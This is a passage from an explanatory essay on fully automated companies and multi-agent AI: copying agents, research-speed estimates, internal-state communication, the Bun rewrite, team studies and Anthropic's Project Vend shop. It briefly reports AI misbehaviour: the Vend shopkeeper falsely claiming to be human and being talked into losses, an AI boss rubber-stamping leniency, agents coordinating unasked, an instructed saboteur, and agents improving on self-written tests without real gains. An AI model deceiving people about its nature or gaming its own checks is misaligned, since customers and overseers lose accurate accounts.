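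Such a model could read the factory's report about the glue together with the warehouse's report about the boiler. It might still miss the connection, but nobody would have left either detail out of a summary. If it did make the connection, the AI would have combined the details, and the people who wrote the reports would be no more closely linked than before.

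## Companies run by AI agents alone

Human employees talk slowly, take years to train, want different things and cannot be copied. A fully automated company might escape all of these limits. This is the main reason to think it could become far more intelligent than existing companies, even if each of its AI agents were no cleverer than a good human worker.

The argument has four parts. The company could copy a skilled agent with everything it had learned. It could run its agents faster than people think. The agents could share one memory. The company could also give them all the same goals, so none would try to win a promotion or protect a department.

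The strongest part of the argument is that an AI model's knowledge can be copied quickly. A human specialist would need nearly eight years of lecturing to pass on ten years of learning. An AI model's knowledge is in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with a trillion parameters of eight bits each would fit on a one-terabyte disk, and a link that carries 100 billion bits a second could copy it in 80 seconds.

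Identical agents with shared goals can still reach different conclusions if they see different information, so a board of copies could face the discursive dilemma just as human directors can. But the copies would have less reason than human directors to lie about their views.

### From automatic corporations to mega-Sundar

*The Automatic Corporation* attributes the drawbacks of being a large company to how little information one person can handle. Managers don't know what is happening on the shop floor, and ordinary staff can't see how their work affects profits. Software could use both kinds of information, so the essay suggests that an automated company might become more productive as it grew. Its last human boss would be an engineer who fixed bugs and watched the dashboards.

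The essay assumes that a human company's output grows with the number of employees to the power of 4/5, so ten times the staff would produce 6.3 times as much. That exponent is close to West's figure for profit, but profit is a poor measure of how well a company thinks. The essay may still be right about managers, but it gives no evidence that software would reverse the trend.

Scott Alexander worried more about whom automated companies would serve. In his 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, he imagined a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent algorithm, and each change raises profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the firm, which starts making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If every company changed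 in this way, the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone.

Alexander himself raised the main objection, that the chain of demand should lead back to people, because the first companies have to sell to people and later ones have to sell to those companies. The exception would be an accidental closed loop, such as one firm that makes mining robots out of steel and another that uses the robots to mine iron for more steel. He also doubted that any of this would happen, because he expected a superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory first. His essay explains how a company could keep pursuing money after everyone who wanted it had gone, but it barely explains how the company would become intelligent, because he assumed that its chief executive was already superintelligent.

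Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews researchers on his podcast, argued in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* that people picture AI as a clever assistant and overlook what digital workers could do together. His example is Google, which could run a million copies of its best engineers or copy a whole team that had worked well. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace all 30,000 middle managers. A central AI, which Patel calls mega-Sundar, would learn from everything the copies saw.

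If AI agents are cheap to copy, computing power becomes the scarce resource, and a firm should use it for the decisions that matter most. Patel suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar, an AI version of its chief executive, which could then simulate thousands of strategies before choosing one. Automated firms could also evolve by copying themselves, varying the copies and keeping the ones that did best. Nobody can duplicate a successful company today, because so much of its know-how is in its employees' heads.

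Patel was only 25% sure that this picture was roughly right. He also gave a reason why one giant firm might not take over the whole economy. A company that plans everything internally can drift from what its customers want, and it finds out only through profits and losses, which arrive more slowly than its calculations. Even if the agents had no conflicts among themselves, the shareholders would know almost nothing compared with the AI that ran their company.

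### Three imaginary companies

Patel didn't estimate how much faster an automated firm would make progress. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) estimates this for AI research by comparing three imaginary companies. The H100 in the table is a powerful AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
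| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | The median at a leading AI company | The usual mixture after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp does 50 years of work in one calendar year because its AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. All three companies can do the same total amount of computing, so they differ mainly in their labour.

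SlowCorp would probably achieve very little in its week. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match its progress in a tenth of a year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they argue it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Their best guess is twentyfold, which would fit a year's improvement in AI methods into less than three weeks.

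They allowed for a parallelisation penalty that gets worse as the company grows. With λ = 0.7, five times as many researchers produce 3.1 times as much, and with λ = 0.3, fifty times as many produce 3.2 times as much. If only labour mattered, working 50 times as fast would raise that 3.2 to about 160. So anyone who guesses 20 is already assuming that the fixed supply of computing holds the researchers back a great deal.

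The comparison could still fail if research needs labour and computing in a certain balance. A hundred times the usual water will hardly increase a farmer's wheat harvest, even though a hundredth of it would greatly reduce the harvest. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that AI companies now use more than ten million times as much computing as in 2012, and the extra computing has kept helping. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans. An ordinary human company would look like AutomatedCorp to these aliens, who could use the wheat argument to conclude that it would hardly do better than an alien company.

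A commenter on the forum copy of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that progress may be limited by how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of the best current models. Computing power has grown enormously, but so have the models, so that number hasn't necessarily risen. The commenter doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have led to models that reason step by step. The reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run experiments close to that size. This would set it back by the equivalent of about four years of progress, which it might soon make up.

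SlowCorp would also suffer from having inherited methods designed for companies with more people and fewer chips, but AutomatedCorp wouldn't get a matching benefit from using unsuitable methods.

The thought experiment is a good challenge to anyone who thinks slow researchers would cripple a company but fast ones would hardly help. The figures of 10 and 20 are guesses, though, and Greenblatt and Lifland don't claim otherwise. They also assume that AutomatedCorp has solved the problem of copies all having the same ideas.

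### Shared mistakes and slow results

That problem may be hard to solve. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.8, the average answer of a million agents is only as accurate as that of 1.25 independent judges. A company could use different models, or give its copies different information and methods. But agents that differ more are likely to understand one another less well, so the company would lose some of the benefit of copying.

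Faster agents would also have to wait for slow results. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that much research may need equipment and laboratories as well as researchers. Drug trials would still take years, and a small shop would have to wait until it had enough customers to test a new design. An automated company could try to avoid the wait by improving its agents on tests it wrote itself, but they might get better at the tests without getting better at anything customers wanted.

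### Agents that don't write to one another

Patel expected AI agents to exchange their internal states directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Most agents now communicate in text, much as people do, but they read and write it far faster.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it has 128,000 tokens to choose from, each choice conveys at most 17 bits. Before choosing, the model computes a list of numbers that represents the text so far. In a fairly small model, this list might contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits. That is nearly 4,000 times as much as one token conveys, though much of it may be useless to another agent.

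Researchers have tried several ways to send more of this information. In 2023 Chau Pham and colleagues had models debate by exchanging weighted mixtures of tokens, which included information about other words each model might have chosen. The models did 0.5% to 5% better than in debates in text. In 2025 Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained a small network to translate one model's working memory into a form that a different model could use. This was about 3% to 5% more accurate than sending text, and about twice as fast. Later that year Jiaru Zou and colleagues let agents built on the same model pass on their working memory without extra training. These agents finished about four times as fast as agents that wrote to one another.

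So far, exchanging internal states has saved a lot of time but made agents only slightly more accurate. Copies of one model have an advantage over two human brains because they already use the same signals for the same things. But Patel notes that text may be useful because it carries so little information, which forces the sender to decide what matters. People can also read text, which makes it easier to find out what went wrong.

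### How much of its research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic said that no part it had measured was fully autonomous. The company used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason to be cautious about the results.

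This is a very fast rise, but leading a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily make the whole company much faster. If that work used to take 26% of the total time and Claude now did it instantly, the company would finish its research only about 1.35 times as fast (Amdahl's law), because the other 74% would take as long as before.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes progress on a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and must reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were almost at the maximum. Reproducing a result is an essential research skill, but it is easier than deciding which question to ask. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic because people couldn't review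 code as quickly as Claude wrote it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is on a path towards companies where 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Those 100 people would still decide what the company should do.

### Sixty-four agents rewrite a program

Agents depend on people much less when they can check their work automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large example. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Zig and later used Claude to translate it into another language, Rust. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude that the company hadn't yet released.

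According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner set up four copies of the project and had 16 Claude agents work on each. He banned slow commands, including the one that checks whether Rust code can run. The agents translated 535,496 lines of code in about two days, and each set of changes had to go through two deliberately hostile reviews. Each agent produced only about 170 lines an hour, so the speed came largely from running 64 of them day and night.

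At that point nothing worked. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that the Rust compiler found. Bun's automated tests also showed the agents where the new version behaved differently from the old one. Sumner says that Anthropic's programming tool had switched to the Rust version by June, and that hardly anyone noticed.

The job suited a large group almost perfectly. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, the agents could work on different files, and the compiler and tests gave them fast, reliable feedback, much as Lean did in Tao's project. Nobody had to invent a product or wait to see whether customers liked it. Sumner also planned the process and reorganised it himself when it ran too slowly, so this organisation still had a human manager.

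### When teams of agents do better than one

The Bun project shows that many agents can finish a huge job quickly, but nobody compared them with a smaller team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and tried four kinds of team:

- The agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers together without checking them.
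- The agents debated as equals until they agreed.
- A coordinator divided up the work and checked the results.
- A coordinator did the same, but the agents could also talk to one another.

Each team had about the same total computing budget as the single agent. For each task, the table shows how the best and worst kinds of team compared with the single agent on average.

| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
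|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Giving a computer typed commands | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide because several agents could search different sources at once, but the steps of each Minecraft task had to be done in order. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the list of available materials to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up much of the budget.

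Teams also tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Better models may therefore make many of today's teams pointless, unless companies also assign harder tasks.

Kim and colleagues report that errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked separately but only 4.4 times when a coordinator checked them. These figures estimate the extra work the errors caused. The task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The results for typed commands and software faults are less certain than the others because each comparison used only 20 problems.

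Equal budgets make this a fair test of coordination. But a company often adds workers so that it can spend more and finish sooner, and the study doesn't measure that benefit.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built a web application. Token use per agent fell up to about eight agents, then rose as the agents used more tokens to coordinate. This looks rather like Brooks's law, but the finding is about token use, so a larger team might still have built a better application. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares such effects with the advantages and disadvantages of size in ordinary firms, and suggests weighing the benefits of each extra agent against its drawbacks.

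A team of AI agents can do worse than its best member would alone. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four agents with no fixed roles. The agents first answered separately, then held four rounds of discussion and took a vote. In one task, they ranked 15 items by how useful each would be after a crash landing on the Moon. The researchers gave one agent the reasoning behind NASA's official ranking. The teams' errors were about 80% larger than that agent's would have been alone, whether or not the others knew which agent was the expert.

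The teams did badly because the agents compromised. In one discussion the expert refused to move a heater up the list, since spacesuits already control temperature, and another agent suggested putting it eighth as a middle position. Errors grew as the researchers increased the teams from two agents to eight. Earlier studies found that human teams usually perform as well as their expert once they know who the expert is. But because the agents compromised, one that the researchers had told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

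The Moon task used two small, older models. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different and mostly stronger models on five sets of hard questions. The teams scored up to two percentage points below their best member on four sets and about ten points below on the fifth, mathematics. When the researchers told the teams which member was the most expert on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five sets.

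So these teams could achieve strong synergy, but only when the researchers used the correct answers to identify the experts, and a company wouldn't normally have those answers. The paper's best-known figure, a shortfall of 6% to 41%, compares teams without this help to an ideal team that is right whenever any member is right. It measures how much of their knowledge the teams wasted, not how far they fell short of their best member.

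In August 2026 METR, which tests AI models, reported that hundreds of agents had coordinated without being asked to.

### An AI shopkeeper and its AI boss

Tests like these leave out a company's most basic job, selling things without losing money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gave that job to AI agents. Anthropic and a company called Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the shop lost money in its first phase, which lasted about a month. Staff persuaded the AI shopkeeper to sell tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

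In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the shopkeeper better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also added two agents. One designed T-shirts and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. The other, named Seymour Cash, was the chief executive.

Seymour Cash, the chief executive, was supposed to stop the shopkeeper from being too generous. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop money. When the shopkeeper asked to treat a customer leniently, the chief executive agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the chief executive had many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because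 both used the same underlying model. A company can copy an AI manager cheaply, but the manager may miss mistakes made by agents that run on the same model.

One of the most useful changes Anthropic made was to have the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before it replied to a request. This made its offers slower and more expensive but more realistic, and Anthropic concluded that bureaucracy matters. Giving a separate agent the job of designing the goods also seemed to help, but adding a boss that was another copy of the same model did not.

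People still had to stock the shelves and step in when customers led the agents into mistakes. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both the shopkeeper and its boss were ready to sign until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. During a vote on the chief executive's name, the shopkeeper believed one employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted and announced that a different employee had been elected to the job.

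The experiment is good evidence of how gullible these models were in 2025, but newer models may do better. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes how the company later moved from the shop to a marketplace.

### One strong model or a society of agents

Some researchers think a machine superintelligence would itself be a society of agents. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in 2026 that intelligence has always been social, and that its next great increase will come from many AI agents and people working together, not from a single godlike machine.

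Part of their evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other colleagues had found that the reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 often resembles a discussion between people with different points of view. When the researchers rewarded simpler models only for correct answers, the models also began to question and correct themselves more conversationally.

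These results suggest that argument helps a model think. They are much weaker evidence for a society of separate agents, because one model produces every voice in the discussion and each voice has access to everything the others have written.

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued more cautiously in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, none of which had general intelligence alone. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. One reason it might appear this way is that a company may not want to pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper specialist can do the job. They wanted safety researchers to study how to govern such networks, for example through reputations and audits. This is a reasonable argument about what could happen, but it isn't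 evidence that networks will reach AGI before a single model does. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) considers a similar question about governing populations of research agents.

The experiments on small teams give more support to the idea that one strong model matters most. In Kim and colleagues' study, better models improved results in every arrangement, whereas teams helped on only some tasks. Pappu and colleagues' teams rarely made full use of what their members knew. But these studies gave agents problems that one agent could attempt alone, so they don't show what happens when a job is too big for one agent to finish in a reasonable time, as the Bun project probably was.

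The Bun project could support the case for one mind or for many, since 64 agents ran at once but all used the same model. They were separate minds by Haugeland's bandwidth test, because each thought privately and passed on mostly finished code. If they had exchanged their internal states throughout the work, they might have counted as one mind by the same test.
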